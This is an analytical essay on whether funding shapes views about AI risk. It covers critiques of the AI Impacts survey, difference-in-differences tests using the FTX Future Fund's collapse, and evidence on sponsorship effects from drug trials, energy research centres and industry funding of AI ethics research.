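In January 2024 the research group AI Impacts published a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, and critics questioned both its funding and its methods. Half of the respondents put the probability of AI causing human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, at 5 per cent or more. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that AI Impacts had received money from Open Philanthropy and other backers of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has increasingly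 focused on AI as a threat to humanity. Some researchers suggested that this money might have influenced the framing of the survey's questions.

The most useful criticisms were about the survey's design, not money. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part, objecting that some questions required respondents to assume that machines would eventually outperform humans at every task. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but later regretted it because the survey didn't specify how extinction would happen. Margaret Mitchell, of the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

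These objections would be equally valid if a chip maker had paid for the survey. Dietterich's refusal also points to a possible bias that doesn't depend on funders' influence. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers, and roughly 14 per cent responded. If those who disliked the framing were less likely to respond, the results would overstate how worried the field is.

Katja Grace, the survey's co-lead author, said that a charge of being effective altruists was "probably hard to head off". She pointed out that she had written one of the best pieces on the counterarguments to the idea that AI will cause extinction, and that her colleagues' beliefs varied more than people thought. Her reply helps rebut the charge that AI Impacts has a party line, but it doesn't answer Dietterich's objection, because people with varied beliefs can still write a leading question.

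Even so, a conflict of interest is sometimes a good reason to discount what someone says. A safety evaluator with no stake in the result might clear 90 per cent of safe models and 30 per cent of dangerous ones. She is three times as likely to clear a safe model as a dangerous one, so her approval should triple a listener's odds that a model is safe. If her employer badly wanted to release its models, she might clear 99 per cent of the safe ones and 90 per cent of the dangerous ones. Her approval should then multiply the odds by only 1.1.

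The listener should then go back to roughly what they believed before she spoke. They shouldn't conclude that the model is dangerous, because her motive for clearing it doesn't refute what she said. If she refuses to clear a model despite the pressure, they should take her very seriously. She refuses 10 per cent of dangerous models and only 1 per cent of safe ones, so her refusal multiplies the odds of danger by ten, compared with seven for a refusal by the evaluator with no stake.

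So listeners should discount a judgement heavily when they have to take someone's word for it and that person would probably have said the same thing whatever the facts, but only slightly when they can check the work themselves. Dietterich and van Erven, for example, could read AI Impacts' questions and say what was wrong with them. Outsiders can rarely check a developer's unpublished tests, so they have more reason to care who pays the people who ran them. The same rule applies to reassurance from a company that sells AI and to alarm from a group whose donors are alarmed.

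### How selection can still change a field

Even if beliefs come first, money can change which views are common in a field. Suppose the worried funder in the earlier example closes, its applicants find no other money, and every group without a grant shuts down. Only the unworried funder's recipients survive, 20 unworried groups and 2 worried ones. The field was evenly divided and is now 91 per cent unworried, although nobody has changed their mind.

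Musk's $10 million gift was about ten times the annual budget of either main institute working on AI risk in 2015. A gift that large could expand a small field considerably, mostly by adding people who already thought the problem was worth studying.

Investors also select among people who are worried about AI. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous and that careful people should build it can offer investors a share in a company, while someone who thinks nobody should build it must rely on donations. Even if both are equally sincere, the first can raise billions of dollars, hire thousands of people and speak to governments as the head of a leading developer.

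## How to test whether a funder's views spread to those it funds

Funders and recipients may agree only because they chose each other. To detect influence, researchers therefore have to follow the same organisations over time and see whether their views change after the funder changes its own or stops funding them. If their views change but those of similar organisations without that funding don't, this is some evidence of propagation, the spread of a funder's views to the organisations it funds.

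No published study appears to have run this test on AI organisations, but economists have run a similar one on American nonprofits. The sudden closure of a large AI funder in November 2022 gives researchers a chance, though not a very good one, to try it on AI organisations.

### The steps of the test

Researchers first need a statement of the funder's view from before the recipients' views changed, ideally with a number in it. The Future Fund, a philanthropic fund that the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its owners supported, made an unusually clear one. In September 2022 Nick Beckstead, who ran the fund, announced a prize contest and published the probabilities he wanted people to challenge. He put the chance of AGI at 20 per cent by 2043 and 60 per cent by 2100. If AGI arrived by 2070, he thought there was a 15 per cent chance that humanity would lose control of it and either go extinct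 or drastically curtail its future. A footnote explained that these were his own figures and not necessarily those of his team or its funders, so a researcher still has to decide whether to treat them as the funder's view.

Researchers can measure recipients' views using published texts, forecasts or surveys. Texts are available for past years and for organisations that would never answer a questionnaire. Language models have made it easier to sort large numbers of them. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, used language models to help screen and classify its material, with people reviewing the results. Whoever classifies the texts shouldn't know who funded them or when they appeared, or they may find the pattern they expect.

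Forecasts are easier to compare, provided everyone answers the same question. Beckstead put the chance of catastrophe at 15 per cent, assuming that AGI would arrive by 2070. A grantee who says 10 per cent without that assumption may agree with him. Surveys can get closer to what people privately believe, but researchers can't go back three years to run one.

The researchers also need a comparison group of organisations that do similar work and began with similar views but don't have this funder's money. Applicants the funder narrowly rejected are the best choice, because they wanted the money too.

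They then follow both groups through a change in the funder's views or its funding. If the funder changes its mind while the grants continue, they can see whether recipients do too. When grants end, they can also see whether recipients start expressing views they had withheld.

The calculation is called difference-in-differences, because it subtracts the change in the unfunded group from the change in the funded group:

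effect = (funded after − funded before) − (unfunded after − unfunded before)

Dividing the effect by the funder's own change of view gives the share of that change that spread to the recipients. The method assumes that the two groups' views would have changed by the same amount if the funder's view had not changed. Researchers can't test this directly, but they can check whether the groups' views moved together in earlier years.

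The method also assumes what *Difference-in-Differences with Compositional Changes* (2023) calls no anticipation, meaning that on average the treated group doesn't react to the treatment before it begins. Grant applicants may well react early, since a group that hopes for money can adopt the funder's language in its application, months before the first payment. The "before" measurement therefore has to predate the application.

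The last step is to separate the organisations that changed their views from those that joined or left. *Good Controls Gone Bad* (2024) proves that a common form of difference-in-differences is generally biased if researchers draw a new sample at each date and the make-up of the groups has changed. Surveying this year's grant holders and then next year's has this problem.

### An invented example

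In this invented example, a funder's stated probability of an AI catastrophe rises from 10 to 20 per cent. Researchers ask its 40 grantees, and 40 organisations it doesn't fund, for their own estimates before the change and again a year later.

| Group | Mean before | Mean after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All grantees (40 at each date) | 12% | 16% | +4 points |
| Unfunded organisations (40) | 11% | 13% | +2 points |
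| Grantees that stayed (30) | 12% | 14% | +2 points |
| Ten grantees that left, and the ten that replaced them | 12% | 22% | +10 points |

The grantees' mean rose by 4 points and the unfunded organisations' mean by 2, so the apparent effect is 2 points. The funder's own view moved by 10 points, so a fifth of that change appears to have spread to its grantees.

However, ten of the original grantees lost their funding. The ten that replaced them averaged 22 per cent, a view they had held before they applied. The 30 that stayed went from 12 to 14 per cent. Together, the two groups average (30 × 14 + 10 × 22) ÷ 40 = 16 per cent, the figure that looked like influence. But the grantees that stayed moved by 2 points, the same as the unfunded organisations, so selection explains all of the apparent effect.

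The researchers should still find out what happened to the ten grantees that left. If they lost their grants because they refused to follow the funder, the 30 that stayed are the more pliable grantees, and their average would overstate the funder's influence. The researchers can avoid this by following all 40 original grantees, whoever funds them later. It also matters that the newcomers' estimates were already at 22 per cent before they sought grants. If they had raised their estimates to win the grants, the funder would have influenced them too.

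The funder may have had some influence even if the estimated effect is zero. Suppose the change in each organisation's estimate has a standard deviation of 8 points. The standard error of the difference between the stayers and the unfunded group is then 8 × √(1/30 + 1/40), or about 1.9 points, which gives a 95 per cent interval of about plus or minus 3.8 points. The stayers could have taken up as much as 0.38 of the funder's move, nearly twice the apparent effect, and this test would probably not have detected it.

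To narrow the interval to plus or minus 1 point, the researchers would need about 490 organisations in each group. By comparison, the Future Fund (2022) reported 76 grants for AI in its first few months. Better questions would narrow the interval more than any realistic increase in the number of organisations. If precise wording and repeated measurements cut the standard deviation to 4 points, the interval would halve.

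### A similar test on American nonprofits

The Coca-Cola Foundation once gave $1 million to an association of children's dentists. The association had called soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay, but around the time of the gift it began to call the scientific evidence "unclear". *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) recounts this case. One case can't show what the dentists would have written without the money, so the study looks for a pattern across thousands of nonprofits.

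American federal agencies must publish proposed rules and accept public comments, which leaves a dated record of who took which position. Bertrand and colleagues matched comments from 2003 to 2016 with gifts from the foundations of large American companies. They compared each company-nonprofit pair with the same pair in other years. This controls for any lasting affinity between the two, such as a drug company's habit of giving to health charities that would comment on health rules anyway.

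A company and a nonprofit were 76 per cent more likely to comment on the same rule if the company had given the nonprofit money that year or the year before. Allowing for years in which either was unusually active reduced the increase to 46 per cent. The baseline probability was only about 0.18 per cent, because most pairs have no business in common.

The evidence on what the nonprofits wrote is weaker. Bertrand and colleagues compared the vocabulary of companies' and nonprofits' comments, giving more weight to rare words. After a gift, the pair's comments were more similar by 6.1 per cent of a standard deviation, but the 95 per cent interval runs from about −1 to +13 per cent, so this could be chance. The researchers also measured how negative each comment was, in case grantees were using the company's words to argue against it. Gifts made no clear difference to negativity, which counts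 against that possibility but doesn't suggest that grantees adopted the company's attitude either.

Much of this may have an innocent explanation. A company might notice that a nonprofit agrees with it about a coming rule, and pay so that the nonprofit can afford to comment. Comparing the same company and nonprofit over time doesn't rule this out if their agreement is new. Bertrand and colleagues doubt that companies time their gifts so precisely, but they can't rule it out. Similarly, an AI funder that became more worried could choose groups whose worry was already rising.

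The closest studies of AI compare groups at one time and don't follow them through a change. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) identified funders from the acknowledgements of AI papers, which is a sensible method, but it compared citations and didn't examine researchers' views on risk. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) is more relevant. It found that high-risk areas made up 4 per cent of papers by AI companies and 6 per cent of those by academics, and it attributes the direction of corporate research to both commercial motives and ideology. This kind of comparison can't separate the two, or show whether researchers' interests changed after they joined a company.

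### How the test could mislead

News can change the views of funders and recipients at the same time. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) discusses the claim that talk of existential risk brought investment into AI, and offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT both brought in the investment and made people more worried. Difference-in-differences removes the effect of news if the news changes both groups' views equally. But a group that studies language models probably learned more from ChatGPT than a group that studies facial recognition, and if the funder mostly supports the first kind, the difference will look like the funder's influence. Researchers should match the groups by what they work on as well as by how worried they were.

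Recipients can also influence funders. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Holden Karnofsky (2016) described how he went from sceptic to advocate of work on AI risk while leading what became Open Philanthropy. He first came across the idea in 2007 and wondered why so few relevant experts seemed concerned. He changed his mind as he got to know AI researchers, saw how people received the book *Superintelligence*, and heard reports from a Future of Life Institute conference on AI safety. This change was a major factor in the organisation's decision to fund the field.

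Notes from GiveWell, where Karnofsky previously worked, list conversations with the Singularity Institute and Jaan Tallinn in 2011 and further meetings with the institute, by then renamed, in 2013 and 2014. If researchers dated his view to the 2016 essay and found that worried groups agreed with him, they could easily get the direction of influence backwards. They should measure the views of both the funder and its grantees at several dates to see whose changed first. Even that isn't conclusive, since a funder may tell its grantees what it thinks long before it publishes anything.

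Some funders have paid for challenges to their own views. Beckstead's contest offered $500,000 for an analysis that moved his 15 per cent estimate down to 7 or up to 35, and $1.5 million for one that moved it below 3 or above 75. Open Philanthropy (2023) ran a smaller successor with $225,000 in prizes. It also gave the Forecasting Research Institute $75,000 for a tournament whose results Open Philanthropy called "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview", and separately recommended $6.3 million in grants for the institute's later research. Essays written for such contests are poor evidence of what grantees normally say, because the largest prizes were offered for disagreeing with the funder.

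A program that scores how worried papers sound cannot detect the topics they leave out. In the sample behind *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, only 6 corporate and 16 academic papers dealt with behavioural topics, and none covered addiction or the relationships people form with AI systems. Researchers could also count topics, using a list they drew up before they knew who funded whom. If a topic disappeared from grantees' work soon after a grant, but not from the work of similar groups, that would be suspicious. If a group had never covered the topic, its absence would be much harder to interpret, since the group may have lacked the interest or expertise.

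### Placebo tests and anonymous surveys

A placebo test looks for an effect where there shouldn't be one. Researchers might pretend that the funder changed its mind a year earlier than it did. If grantees already seem to move towards the funder's new view between the false date and the real one, something else is moving them. Researchers could also ask funded and unfunded organisations about a subject on which the funder has no opinion, such as next year's inflation rate. If the funded organisations change their forecasts more, the two groups probably differ in how they respond to news generally.

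As a placebo test, Bertrand and colleagues looked at gifts made after the comments, because a later gift can't have paid for an earlier comment unless somebody promised the gift in advance. In their strictest comparison, later gifts had no clear link with commenting on the same rule, which makes a long-standing relationship between company and nonprofit a less likely explanation. The test is less convincing for the wording of the comments. Later gifts had a much smaller estimated effect than recent ones, but when the researchers put both in the same calculation, neither effect was generally distinguishable from zero.

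Researchers could test whether a grantee's staff believe what they say, which placebo tests can't show, by surveying them before and after the funder changes its view. Half of each organisation's staff, chosen at random, would answer under their own names and the other half anonymously. If both sets of answers shift towards the funder's new view, staff have probably changed their minds. If only the named answers shift, staff are more likely to be trying to please the funder. If only the anonymous answers shift, staff may be persuaded but cautious about what they say in public.

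Anonymity is hard to guarantee in a group of six people. An outside body could hold the names, give each person a code so that researchers can link their answers over time, and pass on only the code and the type of funder. Some people still won't trust this arrangement, and those with the most to hide from a funder are presumably the least likely to reply.

The researchers will need money too, and may ask the organisations they study for it. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for *Unmitigated?* and reviewed its design, and some of the companies in the sample help fund the two MIT groups that the study names. The paper reports that none of these funders influenced the results. The Future Fund promised AI Impacts up to $250,000 to repeat a 2016 survey of AI experts. Researchers can reduce concern about such ties by publishing their questions and planned calculations before they collect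 answers.

### The collapse of FTX as a natural experiment

A natural experiment is an event that changes conditions for some people and not others, for reasons unrelated to the outcome under study. The collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, comes fairly close. The Future Fund's grantees lost their funding because the exchange failed, and it would have failed whatever they thought about AI. When a funder instead drops a group because it dislikes the group's views, those views cause the loss of funding.

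The Future Fund opened in February 2022 with plans to give away at least $100 million that year and perhaps as much as $1 billion, according to EA Forum's *Future Fund*. By June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. Of these, 76 were for AI and totalled about $20 million. They included $1.5 million for a Cornell mathematics professor and his collaborators and $37,500 for one person's safety research. According to Fortune (2022), the fund's team resigned on 10 November and warned that it would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had committed to.

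Some grantees never received all the money they expected. Others had received it but wanted to set it aside to return to FTX's creditors or depositors. Open Philanthropy invited both groups to apply for replacement funding if they worked in its areas of interest, which included AI risk.

That offer weakened the experiment, because the grantees who got the new money lost little. They also moved to a funder with a similar outlook. Beckstead had relied heavily on Open Philanthropy's reports when he explained his probabilities, so a grantee that had been careful not to annoy him had no obvious reason to speak more freely afterwards. The Future Fund had also existed for less than nine months, so its views had had very little time to spread.

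The collapse also affected Open Philanthropy's own grantees, who would otherwise be the natural comparison group. Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments to longtermist work (work for the benefit of the distant future), in which it included AI safety. It then set a higher standard for grants, because more groups were asking for its money and a fall in Meta's shares had reduced its capital. It estimated that only about 55 per cent of its longtermist grantmaking over the previous 18 months, by value, would have met the new standard. Comparing the two funders' grantees would therefore mean comparing people who had lost a funder with people who were worried about losing one.

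Then OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, less than three weeks after the resignations. A comparison of what AI grantees wrote in the summer of 2022 and the spring of 2023 will show large changes, but most would probably have happened even if FTX had stayed in business. The scandal may also have changed how grantees wrote without changing what they thought. A group might drop the vocabulary of effective altruism only to avoid being associated with Sam Bankman-Fried, FTX's founder.

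So the collapse is a poor test of whether grantees had been adjusting their views to suit the Future Fund. The fund's earlier funding decisions may be more useful. It received over 1,700 applications in an open call and accepted 69. Its first reviewers thought about a fifth of the applications, or roughly 340, deserved fairly close consideration, and the fund accepted 18 per cent of those. That leaves about 280 rejected applicants who sought the same money at the same time and were also rated well by reviewers. But only 15 of the open call's grants were for AI. Even if researchers found 60 rejected AI applicants to compare with the recipients, the interval would be about plus or minus 4.5 points, assuming the same standard deviation of 8 as in the invented example.

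The fund also gave more than 100 people budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars each to pass on as grants. At least 50 others could recommend grants but had no budget. The fund assigned people to these roles partly at random, which is the best protection against selection. If, among the people assigned at random, those with budgets later moved closer to the fund's view of AI than those without, that would be good evidence of influence. But the evidence would be about an unusual relationship, because the fund paid the people with budgets according to how much they gave away and how well, and it was in contact with both groups.

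Researchers could also compare how views changed among groups just above and just below the cutoff Open Philanthropy set when it raised its standard for grants. To set it, Open Philanthropy ranked nearly all its longtermist grants from the previous 18 months, along with some from FTX's funders, and decided how far down the list it would still fund. Groups close to the cutoff on either side should be similar, except that those above it had better prospects of renewal. Researchers would need the ranking, which Open Philanthropy chose not to publish with its announcement. The cutoff is also not sharp, because grants in one tier qualified only under certain conditions. With 20 groups on each side, the interval would be about plus or minus 5 points.

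Later changes in AI funding are harder to use as tests. Good Ventures chose which areas to withdraw from, and its choice may have depended on what groups in those areas thought or did. Anthropic's stock market listing changed the finances of only one company, which had known for months that the listing was coming.

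## What studies of sponsored research have found

Researchers know much more about how funding relates to results in drug trials than in AI research. For decades they have compared trials funded by drug companies with other trials, and have repeatedly found that the company-funded ones favour the sponsor more often, a pattern called the funding effect. This pattern could arise without sponsors influencing the results, because a company may fund trials only of products it already has good reason to think will work.

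### Drug trials

Reports of medical trials usually name the funder, and trials in the same area often have similar designs, so analysts can group the trials by funder and compare the results. Researchers have published hundreds of such comparisons since the mid-1990s, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) reviewed 75 of them, covering more than 8,000 trials, in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review for Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence.

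Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that the drug or device worked (95 per cent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 60 of every 100 independent studies found that a drug worked, about 76 of every 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Differences in study quality, as usually measured, didn't explain this. Sponsored studies even did better on blinding, which keeps patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. But their conclusions matched their results less often than in other studies, which suggests that some of the slant came from how researchers interpreted their results.

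Cochrane's reviewers concluded that sponsorship "leads to" more favourable findings. This wording is stronger than a comparison of sponsored and unsponsored studies supports, because the sponsored studies may have tested better drugs, or tested them against weaker ones. A company that funded trials of only its most promising products could produce the same difference without distorting any trial.

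Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, avoided most of this problem by comparing trials of the same drugs under different sponsors. For example, Wyeth sold the antidepressant Effexor and was the only funder of fourteen trials that compared it with Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better in twelve of those trials, but in only one of the three that had other funding.

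Oostrom found that, across trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, a drug appeared 49 per cent more effective when its own manufacturer or marketer sponsored the trial. It was also 73 per cent more likely to be the most effective drug in the trial. Differences in dosage, length of trial and type of patient didn't explain the gap. Companies also tend to test more effective drugs and to choose worse ones for comparison. Simple comparisons between sponsored and independent trials include this selection effect, but the 49 per cent figure excludes it because it comes from comparing the same drugs.

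Most of that remainder came from which trials companies published. Trials in which the sponsor's drug did well were more likely to be published, and the gap shrank when Oostrom added unpublished trials. So a company could run every trial honestly, with scientists who believed what they wrote, and still mislead doctors by leaving disappointing trials unpublished. In 2005 leading medical journals began to require researchers to register trials in advance, which makes missing results easier to notice. The sponsorship effect was significantly smaller after that, though other medical research practices changed at about the same time.

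A newer study, *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, included 409 industry-sponsored trials. The results favoured the sponsor in 92 per cent of trials funded only by industry and 80 per cent of those with mixed funding. This comparison doesn't control for which drugs were tested, so it can't separate sponsors' influence on the results from their choice of which trials to fund.

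The funding effect doesn't appear everywhere. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* pooled 49 animal studies of cholesterol-lowering drugs and found larger benefits in the independent studies. The industry studies still reached favourable conclusions more often (18 of 19, compared with 21 of 28), although that difference could be due to chance.

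The result may be reversed because a company gains little from flattering results in animals if an expensive human trial then fails. A late-stage trial costs $35 million on average, according to figures Oostrom cites. Similarly, an AI developer may want accurate results from the tests it uses to decide what to build, but care less about accuracy in the tests it shows to customers and regulators.

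### Climate groups and energy centres

There is much less evidence outside medicine. Scientists who reviewed about 14,000 peer-reviewed articles on conflicts of interest, bias and research funding found only seven that discussed fossil fuels, according to Inside Climate News' *Fossil Fuel Funding Is 'Embedded' Across Academia*. But two studies of climate and energy groups are useful here because they examine what organisations write, and a study of AI organisations' risk views would have to do the same.

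In *Corporate funding and ideological polarization about climate change*, Farrell (2015) used software to identify themes in texts by groups that disputed mainstream climate science. The study covered 40,785 texts from 1993 to 2013 (World Economic Forum, 2015), produced by 164 organisations (Common Dreams, 2015). Some of these organisations received corporate money, notably from ExxonMobil and the Koch family foundations. Certain themes, such as the claim that the climate changes in natural cycles, became more prominent among the corporate-funded groups than among the others.

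Because Farrell studied only groups on the same side of the dispute, a general difference between doubters and believers can't explain his result. He also followed the groups for two decades, and a gap that widens over time is better evidence of influence than a gap at a single date. But companies chose which groups to fund, and they may have chosen groups that were already moving towards themes the companies liked. Funding also pays for writers, so a group could publish more on its favourite subject without changing its views. Farrell's data are consistent with his claim that corporate funding "influences" what the groups produced, but also with selection by the companies.

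University research centres are more similar to the academic groups that study AI. In *Favorability towards natural gas relates to funding source of university energy centers*, Almond, Du and Papp (2022) collected reports from 26 centres in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada. They used VADER, a program that applies fixed rules to rate how positive a sentence sounds, to score 1,168,194 sentences that mentioned particular energy sources. Centres that relied heavily on funding from fossil-fuel companies wrote more positively about natural gas than about renewable energy, and as positively about gas as the industry's own trade groups did. Centres that depended less on this funding wrote more positively about solar and hydro power than about gas.

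This design controls for a centre's general tone, because it compares what the same centre writes about gas and about solar power, but it doesn't control for what the centre studies. Jason Bordoff and Geoffrey Heal of Columbia University made this objection in *Comments on Almond et al* (2025). Bordoff works at Columbia's Center on Global Energy Policy, which Almond and colleagues had classed as fossil-funded. He and Heal pointed out that Columbia's centre writes about gas markets and pipeline politics, while many of the comparison centres work mainly on climate change. The study left out Harvard's Belfer Center, which covers topics closer to Columbia's.

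Bordoff and Heal also criticised the scoring. VADER rates the tone of a whole sentence, not its attitude to gas, so it gives a very positive score to "We are all happy because we got rid of natural gas." About a third of the Columbia "sentences" weren't sentences at all, and one of the highest scores went to a list of references. VADER rated 68 per cent of Columbia's 1,556 passages on natural gas as positive. When Bordoff and Heal had ChatGPT rate each passage's attitude to gas, it rated 24 per cent as positive and 65 per cent as neutral.

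Bordoff and Heal have an obvious interest in the answer, but anyone can check these errors. The errors make it doubtful that the study measured attitudes to gas at all, but they don't show that the gap between the two kinds of centre would disappear with a better measure. Bordoff and Heal's ChatGPT exercise covered only Columbia, and the gap could remain if VADER exaggerates every centre's enthusiasm equally. Their point about oil is a stronger objection to the study's conclusion. Most of these funders earn far more from oil than from gas, yet the centres with less fossil fuel money wrote more favourably about oil.

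The study by Almond and colleagues can't separate influence from selection. In their *Response to Nature Climate Change article by Almond et al* (2025), Bordoff and Heal note that Almond and colleagues acknowledge they have no causal evidence. To get it, they would need to know when each centre received its money, but they found that many centres published nothing about their funders. Only 23 per cent of the reports by MIT, Columbia and Stanford between 2009 and 2020 named their funders.

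### How much company money reaches AI researchers

In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, the best-known study of money in AI ethics, Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) examined the financial ties of computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Professors counted as AI ethicists if they had at least one paper on the ethics or social effects of AI between January 2015 and April 2020. Abdalla and Abdalla then checked public CVs for awards or grants from 14 technology companies, including Google, Amazon and OpenAI.

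Abdalla and Abdalla found 49 such professors and could establish the funding of 33, of whom 19, or 58 per cent, had taken company money at some point. When they also counted past jobs, internships and support during graduate study, 32 of the 33 had some tie to the companies. Depending on how many of the other 16 professors had taken company money, the share among all 49 could be anywhere from 39 to 71 per cent.

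The same study found that 48 of 83 AI professors with known funding had taken company money, which is also 58 per cent. Companies therefore appear to fund AI researchers at these universities in general, including some who have written about ethics, rather than singling out ethicists.

These counts show how many people could have been influenced, but not whether anyone was. Abdalla and Abdalla didn't compare what funded and unfunded professors wrote, and an award in 2019 can't have shaped a paper from 2016 unless the author was already hoping for it. The tie might also be an internship from decades ago. The broader category includes 32 of the 33 professors, which leaves only one for comparison.

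Other writers have overgeneralised these findings. Princeton CITP's *The tech industry controls CS conference funding. What are the dangers?* claims that 84 per cent of computer science professors receive industry funding. This is apparently the Grey Hoodie figure for all computer science professors with known records at the four universities, which includes people whose only industry tie was a past job or a student grant. Abdalla and Abdalla also found that 10 of 17 opinion pieces on AI and society in *Nature* and *Science* had an author with an industry tie. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* reports this as 59 per cent of papers on AI ethics in top AI journals.

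Abdalla and Abdalla chose the tobacco comparison partly because it makes readers take conflicts of interest seriously. The Council for Tobacco Research gave university scientists more than $130 million. Much of it funded sound work, but most of the money went to subjects other than the health effects of tobacco. Its lawyers often picked the projects and turned down proposals that acknowledged smoking was dangerous. Lawsuits revealed this by forcing the industry to release its documents. Technology companies have not been forced to make a similar disclosure, and Abdalla and Abdalla don't claim to have shown that these companies intend to distort research. They do cite leaked documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone".

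*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* covers 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences, mostly from 2018 to 2022. Gnewuch and colleagues identified the funders from the acknowledgements. Companies funded about 10 per cent of the papers, public and nonprofit bodies funded 51 per cent, and the rest named no funder. The industry share rose from 4 per cent in 2016 to 11 per cent in 2020, then fell to 9 per cent in 2022.

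| Who funded the paper | Papers | Median citations | Average age of the work it cites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 4,801 | 86 | 4.79 years |
| Public or nonprofit bodies | 25,190 | 44 | 4.92 years |
| No funder named | 19,820 | 10 | 5.03 years |

The difference in citations is large, but it is exaggerated by the paper's main comparison, in which 12 per cent of industry-funded papers were highly cited compared with 4 per cent of publicly funded ones. The percentages come from each group's h-index, the largest number h for which h papers have at least h citations each. An industry-funded paper therefore needed 570 citations to count as highly cited, while a publicly funded one needed 893. The researchers also report a correlation of 0.133 between funding and citations, and take this to mean that funding explains 13.3 per cent of the variation in citations. The correct share is the square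 of the correlation, which is under 2 per cent.

The other two findings are weaker still. Industry-funded papers cited one another more than the average paper cited them, by about 2 percentage points, but publicly funded and unfunded papers showed an even larger preference for their own group. Industry-funded papers also cited more recent work, but the difference was only about three months.

Companies may also fund researchers who are already successful, and they release widely cited software, such as Meta's PyTorch. Citations don't show whether a paper found AI safe or dangerous. The figures do suggest that if company money slanted papers, those papers would be read more than their share of the literature implies.

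Conference sponsorship raises a similar problem. Princeton CITP listed the sponsors of 25 leading computer science conferences from 2019 to 2021, and six of the ten most frequent were Facebook, Apple, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Google's sister company DeepMind. Thomas Dietterich replied that this was not evidence that companies controlled research. He suggested that companies have hired so many professors that academics may be setting the companies' agenda. He added that the conferences he had helped to run covered their core costs from registration fees and could survive without sponsors. But he thought universities had to act as a counterweight to industry in research on who gains and loses power from AI.

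### Company control of the data

A company that owns the data can affect independent research without paying for it. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, argue that technology companies differ in this respect from most industries that scientists study. An oil company doesn't own the atmosphere, but Meta owns the records of what its users see and do. It can study them in private, decide what to publish, and refuse access to anyone else.

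Bak-Coleman and colleagues base their argument on cases, mostly about social media. For example, Meta worked with academics on a study of Facebook's effects during the 2020 American election. It emerged only later that the company had introduced 63 temporary measures that reduced harmful content while the study was running. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to fitting air filters to a factory only while someone measures its pollution. In another project, academics waited almost two years for Facebook data, and several papers appeared before anyone discovered that the data left out nearly half of the users with known political preferences.

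They also found that Meta's researchers applied different statistical standards to findings that were favourable and unfavourable to the company. A study of how Facebook might benefit well-being counted a result as significant if the probability of one at least that strong arising by chance was below 10 per cent. In the election study, people who left the platform voted for Donald Trump 2.6 per cent less, and that probability was 1.5 per cent. It rose to 7.6 per cent after a correction for the number of things the researchers had tested, and they reported no significant effect, although the result would still have met the well-being study's standard. The correction is good practice, and different teams chose the two standards.

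AI developers have similar control over some evidence. Outsiders can't see the results of tests a developer chose not to publish, or the conversations of millions of users, where dependence or worsening delusions would show up. They can question a public chatbot freely and examine the inner workings of a model its developer has fully released.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues also describe "industrial selection", in which companies fund researchers whose methods happen to suit the companies, without interfering in their work. In heart research, drug companies supported scientists whose methods tended to show that certain drugs for irregular heartbeats were safe, and the funding helped those scientists become prominent.

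Studies of sponsored research depend on knowing who paid, but disclosure in technology research is poor. Meta's research blog names more than a thousand people who have received its grants or fellowships, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues found only 472 publications by independent academics that acknowledged the company. Some recipients may not have published anything with the money, but a study that relies on acknowledgements, as Gnewuch and colleagues' does, probably counts some company-funded papers as independent.

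### Which risks companies and universities study

If money affects researchers' choice of topic more than their conclusions, company and university researchers should study different risks. The previously mentioned study of gaps in AI governance research found that the two groups differed only slightly in how much attention they gave to high-risk areas, and it found no paper on addiction from either group.

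The companies and the universities both neglected addiction, so the companies' neglect is not clear evidence of commercial motives. Company money may already have shaped what academics study, since so many have ties to industry. Or the topic may be hard to research without the companies' data, or may not have interested many computer scientists. Comparing companies with universities can't show which of these explanations is right. It would be better to compare academics in the same department and specialism who differ in their funding.

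Gnewuch and colleagues found that 77 per cent of citations in industry-funded papers went to ten fields, compared with 75 per cent in publicly funded papers and 72 per cent in unfunded ones. Industry-funded papers cited somewhat more linguistics, while publicly funded papers cited more theoretical work. These categories are far too broad to show whether any researchers avoided studying risks that were inconvenient for their funders.

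### Criticism despite industry money

Much academic writing on AI is hostile to the companies that make it, which counts against the view that their money has won over the field. *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, a blog essay by a philosopher who is enthusiastic about AI, makes this argument in reply to an open letter. The letter, with over 150 signatories, asked philosophy journals to make authors disclose ties to AI companies. The essayist supports disclosure but thinks that "the vast majority of work in AI ethics is negative", including papers on biased algorithms, surveillance and unemployment, and that a few enthusiasts with industry grants only slightly reduce the imbalance.

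The essay also describes incentives for academics to criticise AI. Journals are more likely to publish an article that finds a problem with AI, and philosophers win grants by describing ethical problems that need more research. Chatbots have also made academics' jobs harder. The Mellon Foundation, which dominates funding for the humanities, prioritises social justice, and the essayist worries more about its influence on research than about Google's.

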